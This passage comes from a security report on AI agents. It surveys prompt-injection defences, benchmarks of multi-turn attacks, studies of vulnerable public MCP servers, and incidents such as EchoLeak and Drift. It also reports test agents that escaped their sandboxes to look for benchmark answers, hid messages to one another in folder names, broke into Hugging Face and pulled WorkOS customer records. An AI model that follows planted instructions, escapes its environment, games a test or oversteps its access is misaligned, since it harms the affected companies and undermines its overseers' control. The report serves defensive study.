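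### Why the two confirmation rates differ

Cui confirmed one vulnerability in 22 behaviours, or about 5%, while Lv and colleagues confirmed 44 on 70 paths, or about 63%. These rates don't establish the relative accuracy of AgentLens, or how dangerous coding agents are compared with other agents.

The studies differ mainly in what they counted. Cui counted 22 sensitive behaviours, many of which turned out to have working protections. The 70 paths had already passed several filters. Each ran from an entry point to a sensitive operation, and AgentLens had looked for weaknesses along the way. Dividing Lv and colleagues' 44 vulnerabilities by the 535 components marked as weak would give a rate of 8%.

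The studies also used different tests for a vulnerability. Cui required evidence that a behaviour was a vulnerability after accounting for guards, authorisation and intended use. AgentLens tried to get past the guards, and counted a success when the agent broke a condition set in advance. The software differed too, since all five agents that AgentLens audited write code and can usually run it. A fair comparison would run both tools on the same agents and use one definition of a vulnerability.

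### Rules outside the model

Fixing flaws in code doesn't stop a model from following planted instructions, so some defences restrict what the agent can do after an injection. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes one such defence, SEAGENT, which maintains a growing graph of tool calls.

SEAGENT uses mandatory access control: software outside the model enforces fixed rules on every tool call, regardless of the model's output. Each tool has five labels, which cover what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether the result may contain personal data, and whether it may contain hostile text. In the tests, OpenAI's o1 model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

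The rules refer to these labels and to the order of events. After an agent uses an external tool that may return hostile text, one rule blocks any call that would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. The rules apply even if the information has passed through other agents.

The researchers tested SEAGENT on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAGENT. The largest change was in the Slack tasks, where the rate fell from 84.13% to zero. SEAGENT also stopped every attack in a second benchmark, InjecAgent.

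The zero is not very surprising, because these attacks start with untrusted text and end in a sensitive action, a sequence that SEAGENT's rules forbid. How often legitimate tasks follow the same sequence matters more, and the researchers measured that on other benchmarks. On one of them, API-Bank, SEAGENT wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more. With SEAGENT, the agent's tool calls were slightly more accurate on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, but accuracy fell from 79% to 71% on tasks that needed two.

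Those runs left out SEAGENT's memory, which carries information from one request to the next. In a separate test with the memory switched on, average accuracy fell from 73% to 68%, and the average time per task rose from about two seconds to between three and six.

Both wrongly blocked tasks involved Wikipedia. After looking something up there, the agent tried to record health data or book an appointment, and SEAGENT stopped it. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so the label would allow the kind of attack the rule is meant to prevent.

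The default rules would let the invented support agent read a customer's question but not reply to it, because the customer's email is untrusted text and SEAGENT's labelling guide gives sending email as an example of a moderately sensitive action. The company could set the rule to ask a person instead of blocking the reply, but then staff would have to approve every reply and would probably start to do so by reflex.

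The evidence for systems with several agents is thinner. The researchers showed SEAGENT blocking one confused deputy attack, in which a malicious web-browsing agent told a smart-lock agent to open a front door. They also measured its speed and usefulness on a larger multi-agent benchmark, but with tools simulated by a language model and the security rules switched off. The results show how much overhead SEAGENT adds, but not how much legitimate work its rules would block.

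### Comparing what happened with what should happen

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, a system that lets an agent act on untrusted text as long as its actions match the user's request. AuthGraph builds two graphs. The first, the authorisation graph, shows which tools the task should need and where each important value should come from. A model builds it from the user's request and the list of tools, before reading any outside text that could mislead it. The second graph records what the agent did.

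Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has altered a hotel listing to include a recommendation for a fraudulent flight and an instruction to visit a web page. AuthGraph blocks the visit because it is unrelated to the booking. It also blocks the fraudulent flight. Booking a flight is part of the task, but the authorisation graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search, and this one came from the hotel search. A rule that only listed permitted tools would have allowed the booking.

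Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. If a user asks the agent to answer urgent emails, for example, the plan depends on what the emails say. AuthGraph can extend the plan after the agent reads them, but only with tools from a list drawn up at the start.

Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. The table gives the results without and with AuthGraph. The completion rates are for runs with no attack.

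| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks: without / with | Tasks completed: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% / 1% | 79% / 76% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% / 1% | 73% / 69% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen-2.5-70B | 15% / 2% | 69% / 63% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-r1-70B | 31% / 3% | 65% / 62% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% / 2% | 53% / 51% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% / 2% | 50% / 37% |

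In most rows, AuthGraph only slightly reduces the number of tasks completed, but GPT-4o-mini completed about a quarter fewer on AgentDyn. Stopping an attack doesn't always let the agent finish the user's task. When Wang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o on AgentDyn, it completed 55% of its tasks without AuthGraph and 47% with it. On AgentDojo, AuthGraph made each task take 1.87 times as long and use 4.23 times as many tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for.

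CaMeL, an earlier defence that fixes the agent's plan more strictly, stopped every attack on both benchmarks, but agents using it completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. Attack rates therefore need to appear next to completion rates, because a defence can stop attacks by preventing the agent from doing its work.

AuthGraph checks where a value came from, but not whether the value is correct. The SEAGENT researchers demonstrated an attack on CaMeL that puts a false value in the expected source. A homeowner asks an agent to let their daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message replaces the daughter's ID with the attacker's, and the agent gives the attacker access. AuthGraph would probably allow this too, because the ID comes from the message, as the user specified. Wang and colleagues list corrupted sources among AuthGraph's limitations, and say it doesn't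 yet track information passed between agents.

### Attacks that take several steps

Most of the attacks on these defences relied on a single piece of planted text. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that unfold over several turns, using 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. In one type, tool chaining, a malicious user splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent and asks the agent to do them one at a time. The attacking model can take up to 20 turns and change its approach after each reply.

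In another type of attack, which Jiang and colleagues call task injection, the attacker plants text in material that an honest user's agent reads. They compared a single planted message with a series that leads the agent from its real task to the malicious one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tool chaining by a malicious user | One planted message | A series of planted messages |
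|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all the planted messages but carried out most of the chained tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its safeguards detect a harmful request but not a series of individually harmless requests that together have the same effect.

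The attacker in the tool-chaining tests is the user, so those figures don't measure the chance that an outsider's email will take over an agent. This attacker gains most if the agent runs under a shared account with more rights than their own. The columns on planted messages are more relevant for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

Testing with a single attempt can also understate the risk. A company that tested GPT-5.1 with one planted message would see attacks succeed about 2% of the time, but an attacker who kept trying would succeed about ten times as often.

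Simple defences helped only partly against tool chaining. Adding a safety reminder to the agent's instructions reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.1 from 94.6% to 75.7%, and a classifier that screens the user's messages reduced it to 48.6%. *ChainWatch* (2026) reports that earlier attacks of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.1. Its review of work on MCP security up to April 2026 found no published defence aimed at these attacks.

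Newer models resist some attacks better than older models do, but not all. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks through tools that web pages offer to agents. Attacks that depended on the wording of a tool's description often worked less well on newer models. In one case, the success rate fell from 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two attacks that depended simply on the malicious tool being available succeeded every time against both Claude models, GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4. A company that relies on model upgrades for security would therefore still have to control which tools its agents can see.

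Chains can also form from components that look safe when a scanner checks each one alone. *CompoSkill* (2026) tests this for agent skills with 380 tasks, on models including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4. It separately measures how often the agent links the skills into a chain and how often the last step does harm. This helps defenders because a chain that formed but failed at the last step may need only one more permission to succeed.

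### What laboratory tests leave out

Test environments rarely reproduce an organisation's real permissions. The agents in AgentDojo and AgentLAB work in simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and workspaces, with tools the researchers chose. A real agent might have far less access, or it might run under the account of an employee who has accumulated permissions over ten years. An attack success rate measures how often the agent does what the attacker wants in the test, but it doesn't show how much the attacker could reach in a particular company.

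The attackers in most of these tests also don't study the defence and adapt to it. The main results for SEAGENT and AuthGraph come from benchmark attacks that were not written to beat those systems. An attacker who knew how SEAGENT worked could look for a mislabelled tool. When o1 labelled the tools in InjecAgent, it rated one that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. SEAGENT's main rule ignores low-sensitivity tools, so a mistake like this could let an attack through. Against AuthGraph, an attacker could try to corrupt the source that the plan relies on.

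AgentLAB's attackers do adapt. In its task injection tests on GPT-4o, the success rate rose to about 80% as the attacker's turn limit increased to five. More attempts to improve each message also helped, but less than more turns did. The attacking model was fairly small, at 14 billion parameters, so a skilled person or a stronger model might do better.

Live data causes problems that a fixed benchmark can't reproduce. A benchmark's mailbox contains a few emails, and the researchers know which are hostile. A company's mailbox may contain thousands, including legitimate instructions from customers, such as "please forward this to your accounts team". A defence that rarely blocks honest work in a test may block it often in a real mailbox. Even if only 1% of attacks succeed, the successes add up if hostile emails keep arriving.

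A company can narrow these gaps by testing a copy of its agent that has the same tools and permissions but uses invented records. The testers should be allowed to see the defences and attack the copy repeatedly. They should also run a sample of ordinary work through it to measure how much the defences interfere with that work.

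## Measurements of publicly available agent tools

A company that tests its own agent learns only about the tools that agent has. Researchers have also examined thousands of public MCP servers to see how many offer the parts an attack path needs. Anyone can download or connect to these servers, so employees can easily add them to a company's agents.

### Three roles in a data theft

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, classified 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers collected from two public directories and a GitHub list. They looked for three roles, which correspond to the parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

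| Role | Example | Tools | Servers | Most common among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in outside content | Fetching a web page | 487 | 128 | Social media servers (28%) |
| Reading private data | Opening a local file | 406 | 155 | Development and testing servers (29%) |
| Sending data out | Sending an email | 190 | 96 | Communication and email servers (37%) |

Zhao and colleagues first used a language model to propose roles for each tool based on its description and input format, and three people checked the proposals. This left 5,666 tools. The team then ran tools through an AI application such as the coding assistant Cursor to test whether each tool did what its description suggested, using planted web pages and invented secrets where they could. They confirmed at least one role for 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total. These tools came from 370 servers (27.2% of all servers), but only two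 servers had all three roles.

The reviewers judged 85.5% of the roles that the model proposed in the first stage to be correct, and found that it had missed 2% of the roles it should have proposed. In the second stage, the figures were 95.1% and 1.2%. These rates describe the model's drafts before people corrected them, so the published counts should contain fewer errors. But the reviewers read the model's reasoning before they decided, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes.

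The 27.2% is probably too low, because tools that never ran couldn't pass the second stage. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that Zhao and colleagues couldn't easily get, for example because signing up required a credit card or a company account.

### 1.6 million combinations

One passage of the paper lists 121 servers that take in outside content, 149 that read private data and 89 that send data out. The overlaps listed beside these counts show that they include only servers with a single role. The counts and overlaps add up to 368 servers instead of 370, which makes no practical difference. Choosing one server from each group gives 121 × 149 × 89 = 1,604,581 combinations that cover all three roles. Using the table's totals gives 1,904,640, but some of those combinations use the same server more than once.

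Neither number is a count of working attacks. A user must have connected all three servers to the same agent, because the attacker doesn't choose them, and most of the 1.6 million combinations probably don't exist in any agent. The attacker must also be able to put text where the first tool will read it, the second tool must have access to data worth stealing, and the third must be able to send that data somewhere the attacker can see. The model then has to follow the planted instructions without anyone stopping it at an approval step.

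If a company connected an agent to five servers picked at random from the 1,360, the agent would have about a 4% chance of having all three roles. The chance would be just over 20% with ten servers and about 60% with twenty. Real agents probably have all three roles more often than these figures, because companies don't pick servers at random. For example, an office assistant that searches the web, opens files and sends email has all three.

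Zhao and colleagues tested ten combinations of popular tools. Nine combined randomly chosen tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from one server. They ran each combination ten times in Cursor, set to act without asking for approval. Nine of the ten combinations leaked private data at least once, but the attack worked in only 36 of the 100 runs. The combination that never worked joined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool that creates folders for a record collection. Zhao and colleagues think these tools had too little in common for the model to use them together.

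One common combination of tools (a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail) was also tested with seven model settings in up to five applications. The attack leaked data in 53 of 75 runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of the 75 runs on GPT-5 or the 75 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A count of tools therefore can't show how many attacks would succeed, because success also depends on the model.

### Chains within a single server

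The three roles cover only data theft, but an attacker can also chain tools to run forbidden commands or change files. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched 90,200 tools on 10,121 public servers for chains within a single server. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a dangerous command into a file and the first to run that file, because the first tool checks the command it receives but not the file's contents.

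The program SCAN-MCP starts by reading the code behind each tool. For each pair of tools on a server, a language model judges whether the first could produce something the second would use, such as a file. Fixed rules keep only chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a sensitive operation. The model then drafts a test attack. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 about chains and the rest about single tools.

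Most of these reports are unconfirmed. Zha and colleagues tried to reproduce all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers, and succeeded with 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains. As with AgentLens, the candidates had already passed several filters, so the high rate doesn't mean that most tools are vulnerable. The 19 working chains came from nine servers, which suggests that about 9% of the servers in the collection have a working chain, although a sample of 100 is compatible with a share between about 5% and 16%.

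The researchers then tried the last tool in each of the 19 chains alone, from the same starting point, and the attack failed every time. This is better evidence than the role counts that checking tools one at a time will miss real attack paths.

SCAN-MCP also misses some flaws. With some of its filters switched off, it found 44 more flaws in the sample, including eight chains, but the researchers could then confirm only 32% of its reports. Servers with 50 or more tools account for 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none in the sample, so the confirmation rate may not apply to them. The program doesn't look for chains that cross between servers. Zhao and colleagues tested nine such chains, too few to estimate how common they are.

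### Tools that can do more than they declare

An inventory built from tool descriptions will miss any access that the descriptions leave out. A server that runs on a user's computer normally has the user's full access to files, even if its tools need only one folder. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for tools that an attacker could use to reach files outside the tools' stated purpose.

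The researchers classified 4,806 servers that they could start and query, from a catalogue of 21,097. Of these, 787 (16.4%) had tools that handle files although the server's main purpose was something else. Some servers need such tools to do their job, since one that gives an agent memory, for instance, has to save its notes somewhere, so the figure isn't a rate of vulnerable servers. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers had no independent labels to measure its errors against.

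Two later stages have measured error rates, based on samples of about 300 hand-labelled cases. When the program flagged a tool for reaching beyond its description, it was right 99.5% of the time, and it missed 2.9% of such tools. When it flagged a faulty check on file paths, it was right 95.3% of the time, and it missed 0.7% of such faults.

The researchers then planted a fake credential outside the folders each selected tool should need, and attacked the tool. They repeated the attack in a sandbox that allowed access only to those folders, and checked that the tool still did its normal work there. They confirmed 150 cases in which the attack worked without the sandbox and failed inside it. Dividing 150 by the size of the catalogue wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the researchers chose promising candidates and counted cases instead of servers. They didn't measure how often the program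 correctly identified the folders a tool should need.

One of the flaws was in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. The server's tool for adding files to a repository accepted a path outside the repository, and its tool for displaying changes then returned the added file's contents. An inventory would have listed both tools as working only on the repository. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

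*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program that flags risky capabilities in MCP servers, such as running commands or opening network connections. The program can search code and descriptions for telltale patterns, or run the server in an isolated container and monitor what it does. It flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) in a benchmark of attacks that use malicious tool descriptions. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, it flagged only the two written in Python when it searched for patterns, but all nine when it ran them.

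These results measure how well the program works, not how common excessive access is. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard give no false-positive rate and tested no harmless servers. The second method gave five of the nine vulnerable servers the same risk score, although their problems ranged from outdated packages to prompt injection. The program may therefore be reacting to something that harmless servers also do.

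In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) studied weaknesses that occur together. They ran code scanners on 222 Python repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars and found at least one possible weakness in 191 (86.0%). They give no error rate. Most of the behaviours Cui reproduced were not real vulnerabilities, and the same may be true of many of these findings.

Of the repositories with a weakness in a tool, 87% also had one in what Kumar and colleagues call the protocol layer, such as a missing login or permission check. They describe this as an attack chain, in which weak access control lets an attacker reach the faulty tool. But missing permission checks alone appear in 154 of the 191 repositories, so at least 81% of all the repositories have a protocol weakness, and 87% is not much higher than chance. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could get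 from one weakness to the other.

### Servers open to the internet

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers by contacting 28,715 internet addresses. Of these servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on a fixed token or API key. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found that one was not an MCP server.

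Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues looked at more closely were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, where anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, also tested live servers for flaws. In four scans in July 2026, Padilla drew candidates from eleven sources:

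- **Certificate records:** crt.sh.
- **Code and package sites:** GitHub, Hugging Face, npm and PyPI.
- **MCP directories:** Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com.
- **Search engines for internet-connected systems:** Censys, FOFA and Shodan.

The scans confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla audited 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Padilla checked those 68 by hand, but hasn't measured how often the automated tests behind the other results are right.

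Of the 414 audited servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth. Some of the 380 required an API key or a fixed token, though Padilla in places calls the whole group "unauthenticated". In the third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. The 91.8% figure is high partly because Padilla's audit left out servers that refused the first request for lack of a login. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, about 70% of servers didn't use OAuth.

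Padilla also counted 687 tools on the confirmed servers that offered command execution without a login. Padilla identified these tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and sent no commands other than harmless tests. If even a small share work as described, a stranger could run commands on those machines without tricking an agent.

### How quickly an inventory ages

Padilla's third scan, on 21 July, confirmed 464 MCP servers. The fourth scan, three days later, found 271 of them and 25 new ones. The other 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers.

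By 24 July, about 42% of the servers on a list made on 21 July would therefore have been offline, and the list would have lacked 25 (8%) of the 296 servers then online. The missing servers are the bigger problem for a defender, because nobody has checked what they can reach. An entry for an offline server mostly wastes time, although any credential issued for that server may still work.

Padilla suggests that some of the 41.6% of servers that disappeared were on developers' laptops that had gone offline or on hosting services that were restarting, rather than deleted by their owners, so some of them may have come back. The loss rate probably falls over time, since temporary servers disappear first and leave the stable ones. Four scans over nine days can't show how many of the listed servers would have survived for a month.

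The riskiest servers were less likely to disappear. Of the 41 that Padilla rated critical in the third scan, 9 (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 43% of the rest. A server that disappears hasn't necessarily been repaired, because its owner may put the same faulty code online at another address. Defenders should therefore identify a server by its code and owner as well as its address.

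*How are AI agents used?* (2026) classified about 177,000 public tools by what they do. Those that only gather information made up 50.6% of the tools but 31.7% of downloads. The same research found that tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, according to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). The three-role classification covers leaks but not changes such as refunds or deletions, so it leaves out a growing part of what agents can do.

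A company could update its inventory automatically whenever someone connects a server or issues a credential, and record when each server last responded. It could also compare two of its own scans taken a few days apart. If little has changed, a monthly review may be enough to catch what those updates miss.

### What public samples say about private deployments

The login figures are the least useful guide to what companies run internally. Many public servers are demonstrations, while a company's own servers are usually behind a corporate login or on a private network. Zhou and colleagues tried to test 1,118 servers that used OAuth and let new applications register automatically. Strict enterprise access controls kept them out of 316, and they tested 119. All 119 had at least one flaw in how they handled logins, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the 316 did too.

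Requiring a login on every server also does little against prompt injection, because the agent has already logged in. The attack path that Zhao and colleagues tested would remain.

Flaws in the software itself carry over more directly. A company that installs the faulty version of Anthropic's Git server also gets its flaw. The damage depends on which files the server can read. It may be able to read fewer files than it could on a developer's laptop if the company runs it in a sandbox, or far more if it runs under a service account with broad permissions.

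The role counts don't show what percentage of deployed agents combine the roles, because public directories list servers separately and don't show which ones people connect to the same agent. Companies also write their own tools for their customer records, payments and internal documents, and these don't appear in the directories. I expect all three roles to appear together more often in a company's agents than in a random selection of public servers, because companies buy agents to move information between systems. But this is a guess, since none of these studies recorded which tools companies actually combine.

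The method works well inside a company, which can use test accounts to run the tools that outside researchers couldn't. For each agent, the company can mark which tools take in outside content, read private data, send data out or change something. The invented support agent's tools would together get all four marks. The company needs to check only the combinations its agents have, including any that arise when one agent passes work to another.

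## Incidents in which agent access was chained

A company can work out which of its agents' tools an attacker could combine into a route, but not whether anyone has used such a route. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence. In the Salesloft Drift case, an outsider stole an integration's credentials and used them directly. In EchoLeak, researchers showed that an outsider could steer Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email, though there are no known victims. In the Hugging Face and WorkOS cases, agents that someone else was testing left their test environments and broke in. The agents' operators say they never intended this.

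### Drift's stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets. They approved the connection through OAuth, and Drift stored the tokens.

Salesloft, which owns Drift, hired the security firm Mandiant to trace the theft. Mandiant found that an intruder had accessed Salesloft's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. Google's threat researchers reported that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to copy data out of customers' Salesforce systems. The intruder was acting as Drift, an application each customer had approved. Google owns Mandiant, so their findings aren't independent.

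The intruder searched the copied data for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud keys. Support tickets can contain these because customers paste them in when asking for help. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all. Workday said it was searching all its support cases for credentials, and that the intruder had reached only a small subset of them. It also told customers never to put credentials in a ticket.

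Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first use Google recorded. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft at first told customers they were safe if they hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Google then found that the intruder had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen.

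A customer couldn't have seen the route through Salesloft's GitHub account and cloud, but its own list of OAuth grants would have shown that Drift could read its Salesforce data, and it could have found the credentials in its tickets by searching them. It could then have considered what somebody could do with a stolen Drift token. A stolen token is likely to do more harm if it belongs to an AI assistant than to a simpler integration. Trend Micro points out that a conventional integration might need only contact details, whereas an AI sales assistant typically needs email histories, calendars, deal records and conversation logs. Bulk reading also looks less suspicious when the assistant is meant to read a lot of data.

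None of this required prompt injection, or even Drift's model. A perfectly obedient chatbot would have leaked just as much.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email and files they can open. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published an attack on it called EchoLeak. An outsider sends an employee an email, which the employee doesn't have to open. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead Copilot to put private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser contacts that address automatically, which sends the information to the outsider.

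Copilot acts with the employee's permissions throughout, so on-behalf-of access offered no protection, as in the earlier example of a finance director whose agent reads a hostile document. The product also had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Microsoft had put defences along this route, including a filter for planted instructions and restrictions on outside links, but Aim found a way past each one. Copilot was designed to read both outsiders' emails and the employee's files, so anyone could have drawn those edges in an attack graph, but the gaps in the defences were unknown. A graph that treated the filter as a complete barrier, as ATAG's did, would have shown no path.

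Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers about five months after Aim reported it, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft is the only source for the claim that no customers were affected. Because no attack is known, this case has no detection time to compare with the others. Customers could have closed the route before anyone knew about the flaw by keeping outside email away from Copilot, but they would have lost Copilot's help with that email.

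### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face's clusters

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. Some of the agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI said the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

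The agents got out of their sandboxes through Artifactory, an internal server with internet access that supplied software packages so that the sandboxes wouldn't need to contact the internet themselves. From 8 July, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to make the server forward their requests. They also left each other messages in its folder names, so a credential that one agent found was soon available to many others.

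On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's processing machines to disclose its own credentials. Later, a second flaw let agents run commands on such machines. After that, the agents relied heavily on permissions and stored secrets. The table shows a simplified version of the main route and leaves out side routes through other companies' services.

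| Step | Acting identity | What allowed it | Could a defender have mapped it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to Artifactory | Apparently an anonymous user, since OpenAI had just withdrawn a shared login | Agents needed software packages | Yes |
| Artifactory to the internet | Artifactory | An unknown flaw in a server with internet access | The connection, but not the flaw |
| Internet to Hugging Face accounts | Hugging Face users | Tokens that someone had left in public | Yes, by searching for exposed tokens |
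| Account to processing machine | The user, then the machine | Automatic processing of uploads, with unknown flaws | The processing, but not the flaws |
| Processing machine to clusters | The machine's service account, then a stored credential | Broad permissions and readable secrets | Yes |
| Clusters to private code | Keys for the internal network and code store | Secrets stored in the clusters | Yes |

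In under 13 hours, the agents went from running their first command to having administrative access in more than one cluster (a group of servers that run programs together). They ran code on 41 processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and messaging platform. OpenAI's counts of machines and repositories give little indication of how many customers' data the agents accessed.

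The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected it "earlier this week", so detection took at most five days. The company gave no exact time. It used a language model to sort its security alerts, and it promised that serious alerts would in future reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

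The safety filters of commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own servers and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Fortune (2026) gave a later count of 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face then closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run.

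OpenAI took longer to notice. Its agents reached the internet on 8 July, but the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems. The next day, its staff asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials they had found and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI then blocked the test, removed Artifactory from the research environment and shut down the family of experimental models behind most of the activity.

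### Where the accounts of the Hugging Face case differ

Two companies with different interests kept separate records of this attack, and the records match on important points. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days reconstructing what the agents did. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with each other and roughly 700 had joined the attack.

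The accounts still conflict on some details. Hugging Face's first notice described two ways of running code on its machines. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarised Hugging Face's later account as one flaw that exposed files and another that allowed code to run, which fits OpenAI's version. Willison's timeline, drawn from a talk by OpenAI, dates the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July.

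It's also unclear how much control the agents had over the clusters. OpenAI says in its summary that they had administrator-level access to one cluster, but in its detailed account it calls this "read-only inventory access". Elsewhere it refers to administrative access across several clusters. The difference matters to defenders because being able to change programs is much more dangerous than being able to read a list of them.

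OpenAI is also the only source for the claim that, in preliminary experiments, agents with the instructions and software it gives its customers compromised outside systems less than 1% as often as agents in the test set-up. If that is right, the case is a poor basis for estimating how often a customer's agent would do the same, but it is still useful for judging how far an agent could get.

### Exposed customer records at WorkOS

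WorkOS sells login and access-control software. On 30 October 2026, its staff noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer database and traced them to an internal tool for the sales team. *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (WorkOS, 2026), published three days later, described an attacker using an AI-assisted attack framework and discussed the rise of attacks by agents. On 4 November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) listed the incident among recent hacks.

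A security researcher then contacted WorkOS. The company explained in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that the researcher had been running security benchmarks with ARTEX, a framework for AI agents that test systems by attacking them, when the agent left its test environment. The first interpretation was reasonable because attackers also use ARTEX. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) describes attackers adopting it much faster than they adopted earlier testing tools.

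The sales tool's API was exposed to the internet by mistake. It accepted a predictable credential that developers were supposed to use only on their own machines, so the agent could log in. The tool collected information from WorkOS's customer database, support system and customer communications, and the agent retrieved records from it in bulk. This access involved two identities, the development credential that let the agent into the tool and the tool's own connections that supplied the data.

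The agent obtained names, contact details, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. WorkOS doesn't say how many customers this affected. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) cites a BleepingComputer report that at least 3,000 companies use WorkOS, though not all of them were necessarily affected.

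The agent had finished the bulk retrieval by the time anyone noticed, five days after the first confirmed access on 25 October. The API did not limit how quickly callers could make requests. WorkOS removed the tool from the internet the day the access was noticed. By the end of the next day it had removed the weak credential, replaced the credentials for connected services and blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools. On 3 November it began testing its own systems regularly with ARTEX.

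An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs, which is good evidence that this agent took the records. The evidence that it did so by accident is much weaker. Neither the researcher nor WorkOS has publicly explained how the agent got out. The assurance that nobody else received the data, and that the researcher has deleted it, also comes from the researcher.

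None of the steps inside WorkOS needed an unknown software flaw. An outside scan could have found the open API, and a check of the live settings could have found the development credential. The escape from the researcher's environment may have involved a flaw, but WorkOS couldn't have mapped that environment anyway.

### The four routes compared

| | Drift | EchoLeak | Hugging Face | WorkOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
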